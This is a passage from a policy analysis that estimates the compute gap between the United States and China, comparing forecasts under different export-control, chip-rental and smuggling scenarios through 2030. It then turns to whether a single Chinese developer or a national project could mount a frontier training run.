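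| Policy on rental | Rented (million H100e) | Accessible (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Left open | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Closed to new capacity, existing tenants stay | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Closed, existing tenants leave | Close to 0 | About 5.0 |
| Allowed only through large US cloud companies | Up to 3.0, depending on licences | Up to 8.0 |

Closing the rental channel completely would reduce the compute China can access by almost two fifths. Ending smuggling for all of 2027 would reduce it by only about 0.5 million H100e. Even if China rented only 1 million H100e, ChinaTalk's figure, losing that capacity would reduce its compute by about twice as much.

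If Chinese firms could no longer rent chips abroad, they could replace only part of the lost computing power with Nvidia's leftover H200s or extra chips from Huawei. Rentals inside the United States are the largest possible substitute, so the effect of closing the channel depends heavily on whether those rentals remain available. The chips Chinese firms had been renting would go to other customers, some of them American, which would widen the compute gap between the two countries a little further.

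BIS could license rentals only through large US cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and refuse licences for smaller foreign clouds. Rhodium Group's looser scenario assumes this approach. It would disrupt existing arrangements less than it might seem, because ByteDance's Johor cluster already involves an American company. American companies are exempt from the new licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia, but they still need a licence if the chips will serve a large Chinese customer.

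China could end up with as much compute under this policy as with no restrictions. The US government would gain information and control, because it would supervise a few large companies instead of many small ones and could cap the total. American developers would bear part of the burden, because they would compete with Chinese customers for the same capacity.

### Renting compared with owning

A chip inside China keeps working regardless of later US policy, but access to a chip rented abroad depends on the contract and on the supplier's government. China's access to a rented H100e is therefore less secure than its access to one inside the country, although both count equally in a forecast of accessible compute.

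A cloud company can also see who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, which an exporter cannot. A customer running tens of thousands of chips together for months would struggle to disguise that as ordinary commercial use, such as hosting a shopping website. But this information helps a government only if the company has to report it, and American providers have no such duty today. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, and ChinaTalk argues that some scheme of this kind is needed even if Washington allows rentals.

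Supporters of renting chips to China say that dependence on American compute would give Washington leverage. This argument is stronger for running models than for training them. A service running on rented chips slows down or stops the day an American company cuts off access. If access ends after a training run, the Chinese developer still has the finished model and can run it on Huawei's chips. Cutting off access halfway through a run would hurt the developer more, but officials could do this only if they knew about the run in time.

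Using this leverage also weakens it, because Chinese companies have now seen Washington put large rentals in doubt with 90 days' notice and have good reason to treat rented capacity as temporary. Some will try harder to own chips. Smuggled ones cost roughly $23,000 to $36,000 per H100e, about what an H200 cost to rent for a year at late-2025 prices. Renting had clear advantages while it was legal, since the price included power and maintenance and the customer ran no risk of seizure. Without legal rentals, smuggled chips become more attractive, so strict rental controls will work much better if enforcement against smuggling improves at the same time.

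## Whole-country scenarios to 2030: how far each policy moves China's share

Forecasts for the whole country combine rental, smuggling and licensed sales with China's own chip production. They suggest US policy on access will matter most through 2027, while Chinese production could matter about as much by 2030. Depending on both, China's share of world compute in 2030 could range from about 5% to more than 20%.

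### Rhodium's four outcomes for 2030

Rhodium Group modelled two US policies, each under both weak and strong growth in Chinese chip production. The transactional policy channels Chinese rentals of computing power through the large US cloud companies, while the strict one enforces controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium argues that neither policy is coherent unless Washington first shuts down smuggling and unregulated rental.

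The gaps in the table compare total stocks, and the shares assume that other countries hold 10% of world compute.

| US policy | Chinese production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | China's share in 2027 | China's share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 7 | 5 | 11.3% | 15.0% |
| Transactional | Strong | 7 | 3 | 11.3% | 22.5% |
| Strict | Weak | 12 | 17 | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| Strict | Strong | 12 | 5 | 6.9% | 15.0% |

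If other countries held 20%, every share would be a ninth lower. The transactional shares are slightly too low because chips that Chinese firms rent in the United States count toward both countries' totals. If Chinese firms rented a third of their compute there in 2030, removing the double count would raise the 22.5% share to about 24.5%.

China would have 6% as much compute as the US in the worst case for it, 20% in either middle case and 33% in the best. Strong production therefore adds about 14 percentage points under the strict policy and 13 under the transactional one, and looser access adds the same amounts. The ratio of US to Chinese compute falls much further with strong production under the strict policy (from 17 to 5) than under the transactional one (from 5 to 3), but much of that contrast arises because China's compute, the divisor, is so small in the worst case. Rhodium rounds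 these ratios, so the percentages could be off by several points, but the two effects seem similar in size and seem to add together.

These results count against the argument that strict controls backfire by making China self-reliant. Even if strict controls guaranteed strong Chinese production and the transactional policy ruled it out, the gap in 2030 would be 5 under both policies, so China would have no more compute under strict controls. The argument could still hold for the 2030s, because China would keep its factories, while Washington could cut off China's access to rented compute.

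Rhodium thinks a muddled middle path between the two policies is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of technology executives in the White House rises and falls. If a middle path gave China half the extra compute that the transactional policy would, the gap in 2030 would be about 7.7 and China's share 10% with weak production, or about 3.8 and 19% with strong production.

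Nanos and colleagues expect a more lasting change, writing that "the status quo is not coming back". Conditions in early December 2026 are closer to the strict policy, since Nvidia has halted H200 sales to China and server shipments to much of Southeast Asia. But Nvidia could resume both, and BIS could approve large rentals case by case, so a few weeks of disruption are weak evidence about policy in 2030.

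### What losing rentals would do by the end of 2027

In October 2026, before BIS restricted rentals, IFP forecast that the compute accessible to Chinese firms would rise from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). IFP expected rentals to grow fastest, from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e.

| China's accessible compute (million H100e) | 2026 | End of 2027 |
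|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Inside China | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 |

IFP expected US-designed chips to provide about 65% of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100e. If all the rented chips are US designs, 2.9 million H100e of that would be inside China, alongside 3.1 million H100e of Chinese-designed chips.

The figure for Chinese designs looks reasonable. China had about 0.9 million H100e of Chinese-designed chips in early 2026, and Huawei may add roughly 0.9 million in 2026 and 1 million in 2027, for a total of 2.8 million. Cambricon, Alibaba and other designers could supply the rest.

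IFP's figure for US designs inside China looks high under present conditions. Earlier legal purchases, the H200s delivered in 2026 and smuggled chips (Epoch AI's estimate, extended at the 2025 rate) add up to about 2.2 million H100e. The remaining 0.7 million in IFP's figure would have to come from more licensed sales or faster smuggling. IFP made its forecast before Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China, so it may have expected those sales to continue.

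The next table shows how much losing rentals would lower the forecast. It uses a world total of 138 million H100e at the end of 2027, which extends the earlier estimate for 2026 by assuming that Nvidia makes 48 million H100e in 2027. Both totals are upper limits, so the table may somewhat understate China's shares.

| Case | Accessible compute at the end of 2027 (million H100e) | Share of world compute |
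|---|---|---|
| IFP's forecast | 8.8 | 6.4% |
| Rentals stay at 1 million | 7.0 | 5.1% |
| No rentals | 6.0 | 4.3% |
| No rentals, and no smuggling during 2027 | 5.5 | 4.0% |

Losing all rented compute would cut China's accessible compute by 32% and widen the compute gap by 47%. China would still have 30% more compute than in 2026, but its share would fall because the world total would grow about 2.4-fold over the same period.

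IFP's quantities also help explain Rhodium's gaps for 2027. Suppose the gap is 6 in 2026 and US compute grows 2.4-fold in 2027, in line with the world total. If China reaches IFP's 8.8 million H100e, the gap rises to 7.4. Without rentals or new smuggling, China reaches only 5.5 million and the gap rises to 12. Rhodium's figures are 7 and 12, so enforcement would not need to have an unusually large effect to double the gap as Rhodium projects.

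Forecasters agree much less about the starting point. A gap of 6 implies that China has 13% of world compute, but IFP's 4.6 million H100e is about 8% of the 58 million that Epoch AI's projections imply for the end of 2026. Other recent estimates fall in between. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, puts the gap at about 9, which would give China a 9% share. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay published by the Hoover Institution in November, puts it at roughly 7, or 11%.

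Part of the disagreement probably comes from how forecasters count chips. Epoch AI's projection for Nvidia may count 4-bit speed in full, and it includes chips that nobody has installed yet. Both choices lower China's share. The forecasts are therefore more useful for estimating how far a policy would move China's share than for estimating the exact share.

ServerNews also reports IFP's estimate that the United States has a 16-fold lead in compute for training AI. That figure should not be used in the same calculation, because the national gap also includes the chips that run finished models.

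### Older forecasts that assumed looser rules

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI progress, estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and other countries 10%. In 2025 it forecast that these shares would stay about the same through 2027. It assumed that China would keep smuggling chips about as successfully as before and would make more of its own.

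The forecast was based partly on Chinese companies spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones. The AI Futures Project also estimated that export controls made compute around 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Together, these figures imply that US companies were gaining 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6). China's share of new compute would then be about 12%, below its 15% share of the existing stock, so its share of the stock should have gradually fallen even without tighter controls.

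ChinaTalk put China's share of world compute at 14% in early 2026, which fits the forecast well. A steady 15% through 2027 now looks unlikely. Even under Rhodium's transactional policy scenario, China's share is only 11% that year, and IFP's forecast, which assumed open rentals, implies about 6% when measured against Epoch AI's world total.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two outcomes for 2028, comparing AI models instead of chips. In one, the US tightens controls on smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking tools, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, the US fails to act or loosens controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic develops models that compete with Chinese ones, so it has a commercial interest in tighter controls.

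Neither lead can be converted into a share of world compute. The scenarios also differ in whether Washington stops Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones, so compute alone does not explain the difference in months. Anthropic cites a study estimating that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. This is close to the 11 to 12 times that IFP calculated in 2025 for a year with no exports but some smuggling. If it is the same figure, it compares the compute each country adds in one year, not the total each has.

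China's chip production is weak in both of Anthropic's scenarios. That is reasonable for 2028, when Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1 million H100e using Chinese memory. But the scenarios cannot show how the result would change if Chinese production were strong, which is the main uncertainty in Rhodium's strict scenario for 2030.

### The forecasts compared

The table converts gaps into world shares on the assumption that other countries hold 10% of world compute. IFP's shares are instead based on the world totals implied by Epoch AI's projections.

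| Forecast and date | What it measures | Policy assumed | Result | China's approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Stock of advanced AI chips | Weakly enforced controls; smuggling continues | Little change from 2024 to 2027 | 15% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Lead of US models in 2028, in months | Tighter controls | 12 to 24 months | Does not convert |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Lead of US models in 2028, in months | Controls unchanged or looser | A few months | Does not convert |
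| Study cited by Anthropic | US compute ÷ Chinese compute | Tighter controls on access to US compute | 11 | 7.5%, possibly of one year's additions |
| IFP, October 2026 | Accessible compute, in H100e | Rental open; H200 licences available | 4.6 million in 2026, 8.8 million in 2027 | 8%, then 6% |
| Rhodium, December 2026 | US installed compute ÷ compute available to Chinese firms | Transactional | 7 in 2027; 5 or 3 in 2030 | 11% in 2027; 15% or 22.5% in 2030 |
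| Rhodium, December 2026 | US installed compute ÷ compute available to Chinese firms | Strict | 12 in 2027; 17 or 5 in 2030 | 7% in 2027; 5% or 15% in 2030 |

Only Rhodium's forecast postdates the November rule. The IFP forecast is still useful as an estimate of what China would have had without it.

### Access matters first, production later

The effect of each change in 2027 depends mainly on how quickly it can add or remove working chips. The table ranks the possible changes by their effect on IFP's forecast of 8.8 million H100e at the end of that year.

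| Change | Effect on China's accessible compute (million H100e) |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms lose all rentals | −2.8 |
| Huawei doubles its expected 2027 output | About +1.0 |
| Smuggling stops for all of 2027 | −0.5 |
| Nvidia sells China its remaining H200 stock | About +0.4, unless IFP already counted these chips |
| Congress passes the MATCH Act | Close to 0 |

Rentals come first because BIS can affect a large number of chips within months. Huawei is unlikely to double its output in 2027, since its supply of foreign memory is running out and a chip takes months to make. Even if it did, the extra chips would provide less than 1% of world compute. McGuire calculated that if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

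By 2030, Chinese factories will have had time to expand. In Epoch AI's optimistic case and more cautious versions of it, output that year ranges from 3 million to 18 million H100e, depending on how much memory China makes and how efficiently Huawei uses it. The difference is larger than all the compute IFP expected China to have in 2027.

US policy will still influence that production because controls on tools and memory affect how fast China can expand it. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of advanced chips without foreign suppliers in the early 2030s if enforcement remains mediocre. Strict enforcement that also covers key equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. On that view, the strict policy makes weak production more likely, and a gap of 17 in 2030 is more likely than a gap of 5.

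Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so the evidence so far favours the AI Futures Project's view over the opposite view held by supporters of chip sales to China. US policy on tools and HBM in 2026 and 2027 may therefore have its largest effect on compute around 2030, though it hardly changes the 2027 figures.

Rhodium's strong production case also looks optimistic compared with Epoch AI's projections. If Nvidia makes 100 million H100e in 2028, its output then stops growing, and three quarters of its chips go to the United States, US compute from Nvidia chips alone would reach nearly 300 million H100e at the end of 2030. For a fivefold gap, China would need nearly 60 million.

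Under strict controls, nearly all the growth in that total would have to come from Chinese factories. If Huawei's output rose from 1 million H100e in 2028 to 18 million in 2030, the top of Epoch AI's optimistic case, China would have about 30 million H100e in Huawei chips and older foreign chips. Other Chinese designers might raise the total to roughly 40 million. The gap would still be a factor of 7 to 10.

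The gap would fall to 5 only if China outperformed even that case or US growth slowed further. Weak Chinese production would leave the gap well above 17 if US supply grew as fast as Epoch AI expects. Whether it can grow that fast will depend heavily on money and electricity. The four outcomes are therefore a better guide to how access and production combine than to the exact gap in 2030.

### Spending and chip prices

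Chinese companies would struggle to pay for a rapid expansion even if the chips were available. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and an average of more than $160 billion for each American company.

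Replacing rented compute would use up much of the money China has for data centres. IFP expected Chinese firms to rent 2.8 million H100e in 2027. Buying that much compute instead would cost about $67 billion with Huawei's 950PRs, at roughly $12,000 a chip, or about $210 billion with its 950DTs. Beijing's national data-centre plan provides about $59 billion a year for everything, including buildings and power. Renting spreads the cost over several years, so companies that lose access would need far more money upfront.

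Strong production by 2030 would require much cheaper Chinese chips. At the 950PR's current price per unit of computing power, the 12 to 18 million H100e in Epoch AI's optimistic case would cost $290 billion to $430 billion. Better yields and denser chips should reduce the price and would also raise production, so without them China would be short of both chips and money.

Spending could limit American growth too. Nvidia's B300 costs about $12,000 per H100e, so 100 million H100e in 2028 would cost $1.2 trillion at today's price. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that companies and governments worldwide were set to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres of all kinds in 2026. Either compute must become considerably cheaper or spending must keep rising quickly. If investors pulled back, the US stock would grow more slowly and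 the gap would narrow even if Chinese production did not increase.

The compute US companies would gain if chips were kept from China would make little difference to the national gap in 2027, although CNAS (2026) argues that every chip exported to China is one fewer for US companies and allies. If American companies took over all 2.8 million H100e that China would have rented, US compute would rise by less than 3%, while China's would fall by nearly a third.

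### Electricity limits America more than China

China has far more electricity for data centres than AI chips to use it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study that maps individual buildings, estimates that China will have over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. The US therefore leads by about 2.3 to one in capacity, but most estimates put its lead in AI compute between six and nine to one. The capacity figures include data centres for ordinary websites and business software, and published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

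A rough calculation also suggests that power will not limit China's AI computing in 2027. At the worldwide average of about 0.67 kilowatts per H100e, the 6 million H100e that IFP expected inside China would use 4 gigawatts. If Chinese chips needed twice as much power as American ones for the same computing, the total would be about 6 gigawatts, or a quarter of the capacity that Everlyn and colleagues estimate for 2026.

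Huawei's data-centre campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China by AI computing capacity, with up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images that the campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has abundant energy, but Huawei's chips are slower and less efficient than Nvidia's.

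Power is a more serious problem for the United States. If it held three quarters of world compute at the end of 2027, it would have about 104 million H100e. At 0.67 kilowatts each, these would need 70 gigawatts, more than all American data centres will have at the end of 2026. Newer chips use less power per H100e, so the actual need should be lower, but the country would still have to add a lot of capacity. Rhodium's earlier report, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), identifies energy supply and transmission as the main limits on AI data-centre growth outside China.

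Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled how such limits affect the returns on a data centre. In their model, a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. The United States is at or near the top of their ranking of countries, but would fall to fifth if its projects took a year longer. The model does not estimate a national compute gap, but its result on delays can be applied to one.

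Suppose US compute would otherwise grow from 44 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 104 million a year later, but a power shortage delayed half of the new chips until 2028. The United States would then have about 74 million H100e running at the end of 2027, 29% fewer than planned. The gap Rhodium projects under the strict policy would fall from 12 to about 8.5, most of the way to the 7 it projects under the transactional policy. A forecast based on chip shipments would not include this effect.

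*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, *The Straits Times*, 2026) argues that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the AI gap. This argument is stronger for 2030 than for 2027. If China had 30 million H100e by 2030, mostly Chinese chips that used twice the present average power, it would need about 40 gigawatts for AI alone. The ability to build power stations and data centres quickly would be a real advantage at that scale, but only after China had solved its chip shortage.

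### Chinese retaliation

Beijing can respond to tighter controls by restricting materials that American companies and their suppliers need. Goujon and colleagues conclude that China dominates the supply of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries. These materials are essential at nearly every stage of making electronics, including chips. They expect a Chinese embargo to affect robots, vehicles and other devices most directly, so it would not necessarily stop data-centre construction. It could still delay some chips and power equipment.

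The threat of retaliation could change the compute gap more than retaliation itself. If Chinese production is weak and Washington chooses the transactional policy over the strict one because it fears an embargo, China's share in 2030 would be 15% instead of 5%, based on Rhodium's figures. An embargo would have to cut US compute by about 70% to produce the same gap.

An embargo that slowed Nvidia's production would also hurt China as long as Chinese firms relied on US-designed chips for about 65% of their compute. Strict controls would reduce that reliance, so Beijing would have less to lose from an embargo. The risk of retaliation could therefore grow as the controls take effect, particularly if Chinese chip production is also strong.

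## From national stock to a frontier training run

China could have between 5.5 million and 8.8 million H100e at the end of 2027, depending on how US policy treats smuggling and rental. Either total would be enough to train a frontier model, but dozens of Chinese companies share these chips and need most of them for other work, so no single developer can count on having enough.

### What a single developer can use

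Even in the United States, the leading AI developers use only part of the country's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five American developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Chinese companies seem to have smaller shares. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put DeepSeek's at barely 1% of the world total. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of Chinese ones.

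Developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. In 2024, experiments used more of its research compute than final training runs did. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, suggests that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model.

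Chinese developers also have to work with several incompatible kinds of chip. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025, and another Chinese designer, Iluvatar CoreX, had delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year. These chips use different software, networks and number formats from Huawei's Ascend chips, so Cunningham doubts that a developer could combine them with Ascends in one tightly synchronised training run. They can still handle experiments and customer requests, which frees more Ascends for training.

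Even identical chips are hard to link. In Huawei's Atlas 950 system, 64 chips form a rack, 16 racks form a pod and eight pods form the full system. Huawei advertises a connection of 1 TB per second for each chip, but Epoch AI points out that this is only the speed at which a chip can send data into the network, and that distant chips have to share the network.

### How many chips a training run needs

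Forecasters measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations. The number of chips it needs is:

*chips = training operations ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time)*

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training calculations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, it completes about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. A training run of 10²⁷ operations therefore needs about 290,000 H100e to finish in that time, and a run of 10²⁸ needs about 2.9 million.

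A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are inefficient, because chips and methods improve so quickly that it is better to start later. Training with 8-bit numbers can also halve the number of chips needed, provided that utilisation does not fall.

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. The table extends this trend from Grok 4 and compares it with growth of 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of world chip sales.

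| Date | Growth per year | Training operations | H100e needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 5-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 million |
| Mid-2027 | 2.5-fold | 3 × 10²⁷ | 0.9 million |
| Mid-2030 | 5-fold | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 460 million |
| Mid-2030 | 2.5-fold | 5 × 10²⁸ | 14 million |

Fivefold growth is possible for 2027. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, just enough for the larger 2027 run. But fivefold growth is very unlikely to last until 2030, when a single run would need more than the 300 million H100e of Nvidia chips that the United States might have by then. Longer training times, which have provided about a third of past growth, will also soon stop adding to it because of the nine-month limit.

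Individual models can depart from the trend in either direction. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it did for GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion over the same period. A developer's largest training run is therefore an unreliable guide to its total compute.

### Training on Ascend chips

Chinese developers can train large models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but so far only well below frontier scale. DeepSeek could not complete its R2 training run on Ascends even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model partly on Ascends, but Cunningham finds no proof that this included pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from trillions of words. The later stages mostly involve running the model repeatedly, which suits Ascends better.

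The best evidence that pre-training works on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which reports using more than 50,000 of them to train LongCat 2.0. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. With 35 trillion tokens, this gives about 10²⁵ operations for LongCat, a fiftieth as many as for Grok 4. Using all the parameters for every token would have taken 33 times as much compute.

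Meituan did not name the chip but disclosed that it had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800. That rules out the 910C and the 950, so Cunningham thinks Meituan used the older Ascend 910B or a similar chip, and estimates that the run took about 33 days. Meituan also claims that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. It has not published the duration, utilisation or failure rate, so the run shows that Chinese chips can complete such a run but not how efficiently. LongCat performs below the leading models.

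Ascends are weaker at training than their H100e ratings suggest. On paper, Nvidia's GB300 is about five times as fast as an Ascend 950DT in the same number format. Cunningham estimates that it is eight to ten times as fast in a real training run, after accounting for communication delays and failures. For training, a 950DT's H100e rating should therefore be cut by roughly 40% to 50%.

The same adjustment raises the number of chips that a frontier run needs. Huawei has reported 30% utilisation on about 6,000 Ascends. If a much larger cluster achieved the same utilisation and made progress three quarters of the time (the top of Cunningham's range for LongCat), a run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days would need about 520,000 H100e instead of 290,000. That is just over 1 million Ascend 950s, about as many as Huawei may make in all of 2026.

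### Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei's Horinger campus gives a more concrete idea of what China can assemble in one place. Cottier and Bye estimated its power capacity by measuring the cooling equipment on each building in high-resolution satellite images. This equipment removes the servers' heat, so its size indicates how much power the building can use. Their estimate of 286 megawatts covers four buildings and excludes the northern part of the campus, which has too little cooling for many AI chips. There were signs that three of the four buildings were already operating, including moving fans and what looked like water vapour.

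Cottier and Bye then worked out which chips each building likely held, assuming that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, which together equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 104,000 H100e when the fourth building opens in December 2026, and 141,000 when a building with Ascend 950s opens in early 2028. It assumes that servers fill only 76% of the racks, the reported average for the area. By then, Hyperion would have 26 times as much computing power as Horinger.

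Horinger may not be China's largest site. Cottier and Bye think two others, Huawei's at Wuhu and VNET's at Ulanqab, could match or slightly exceed it, and Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Zhangbei campus at about 130,000 H100e. None comes close to the American record for a single site, which has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Under the Ascend assumptions above, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 21 months on Horinger's present chips and a year on the chips it should have in 2028. Both exceed the nine-month limit, and by 2028 the largest American runs will probably be several times bigger than this one. A Chinese developer that wants to train at frontier scale will have to build a much larger site, link several sites or rent chips abroad.

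### The leading developers compared

The five American developers that Epoch AI tracks used about 6.1 million H100e in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
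| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

That is more than twice the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated for all Chinese firms a few months later. Assuming that China's five largest developers used between a fifth and two fifths of the Chinese total, the American five had 5 to 11 times as much as they did. A ratio of 10 to 1 would mean that the Chinese five used about 610,000 H100e, roughly as much as SpaceXAI alone.

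The gap between the two countries' largest developers is probably smaller. Parrack puts a leading American developer's advantage over its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one, compared with nine to one for the two countries. Dividing OpenAI's figure by 3.5 gives the Chinese leader about 500,000 H100e. Only a company that rents computing power on a large scale could plausibly have that much, and ByteDance is the most likely candidate. Besides the cluster it uses with Oracle in Johor, it has rented Blackwell chips from a Malaysia-based company, according to Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026).

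Sites in Johor can be far larger than those in China. Epoch AI estimates that one at Nusajaya had 490,000 H100e in October 2026, six times as many as the site at Horinger. Epoch AI does not identify the users, so it is unclear how much of this computing power serves Chinese companies.

At a summit hosted by Tsinghua University, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said the American advantage in compute was one to two orders of magnitude, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Speakers at the summit gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years.

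### Concentrating chips in one laboratory

A country with fewer chips could still train a frontier model by giving most of them to one developer. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It argued that these totals mattered less than whether one Chinese laboratory could match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000 chips. It said China could do this and might keep pace as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips.

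This argument was strong at the end of 2025. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China puts two thirds of its compute into one national project. Two thirds of ChinaTalk's total would be 1.9 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI had. But rented chips made up more than a third of that total, and Beijing cannot easily take over data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Two thirds of the chips inside China would be 1.2 million H100e, about as many as Anthropic had.

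The next table applies the argument to the end of 2027, using the totals from the whole-country scenarios.

| Policy regime | China's accessible compute (million H100e) | One developer with 10% of it | National project with two thirds of the chips inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls, with no smuggling in 2027 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 3.7 |
| Rules as they stand, if BIS refuses large rentals | 6.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
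| Licensed sales, with rental open | 8.8 | 0.9 | 4.0 |

For a single training run in 2027, whether China concentrates its compute in one project would matter more than which export controls the US adopts. Concentrating it would give the leading project four to seven times as much compute, while the loosest US policy would give China only 1.6 times as much as the strictest. A developer with a tenth of China's total would have barely enough for the smaller 2027 run, of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, and only under the loosest policy. A national project would have enough for the larger run in every case, at least in theory.

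In practice, a national project would fall short of these figures. About half of the compute inside China would come from Chinese-designed chips, which are less efficient for training, and the project would have to divide its mix of chips among several clusters. CSIS cites reports that Chinese developers already train models across separate data centres, but this requires methods that tolerate slow connections between sites. Beijing would also have to take chips from companies that use them to serve customers.

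Rental matters more to individual companies than to a national project. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). A company can rent a large block of matching Nvidia chips without waiting for Beijing to allocate any. If BIS refuses such rentals, Chinese companies will have a stronger reason to accept a national project.

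Large H200 sales would have made a national project much less necessary. McGuire considered a case in which Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance each received 750,000 H200s in 2026 and 1,125,000 more in 2027. With 750,000 H200s, a company could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 39 days, or a run five times the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. By the end of 2027, each company could do more than twice as much computation in the same time. McGuire noted that 750,000 H200s in one place would be nearly three times as powerful as the largest data centre then operating, though Colossus 2 has since become more powerful than that.

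ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. A cluster of that size would need eight years to perform 10²⁷ operations, but it could complete a training run the size of the one for Kimi K3, a well-regarded model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in about 70 days. Small deliveries can therefore help Chinese developers a great deal without bringing them to frontier scale.

Concentrating its computing power would help China less as frontier training runs grow. If OpenAI only kept its share of world compute, it would have about 12 million H100e at the end of 2027, more than China's total under any of the three policies. In 2030, a frontier training run would need 14 million H100e for 100 days even on the slower growth path. Under tighter controls with weak Chinese production, China would have only about 8.5 million in total if its chipmakers kept adding 1 million a year. With strong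 production, it might have 30 million to 40 million, and concentrating them could again make a frontier run possible.

A developer could stretch these limits by training for nine months with 8-bit numbers, which would let it complete the 2030 run on about 2.6 million H100e. This would make a very large Chinese model possible but wouldn't close the gap, because American developers could use the same methods on far more chips. CSIS likewise expects China's patchwork of chip sources to fail once a single run requires millions of chips.

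### Why a large compute gap can mean a lag of months

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the compute figures might suggest. Brookings puts the lag at several months or more, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 27 November 2026) reports that it could reach nine months.

Part of the explanation is that frontier runs grow so quickly. A developer whose runs are ten times smaller than the largest ones is only as far behind as the time it takes those runs to grow tenfold:

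*lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth of frontier runs)*

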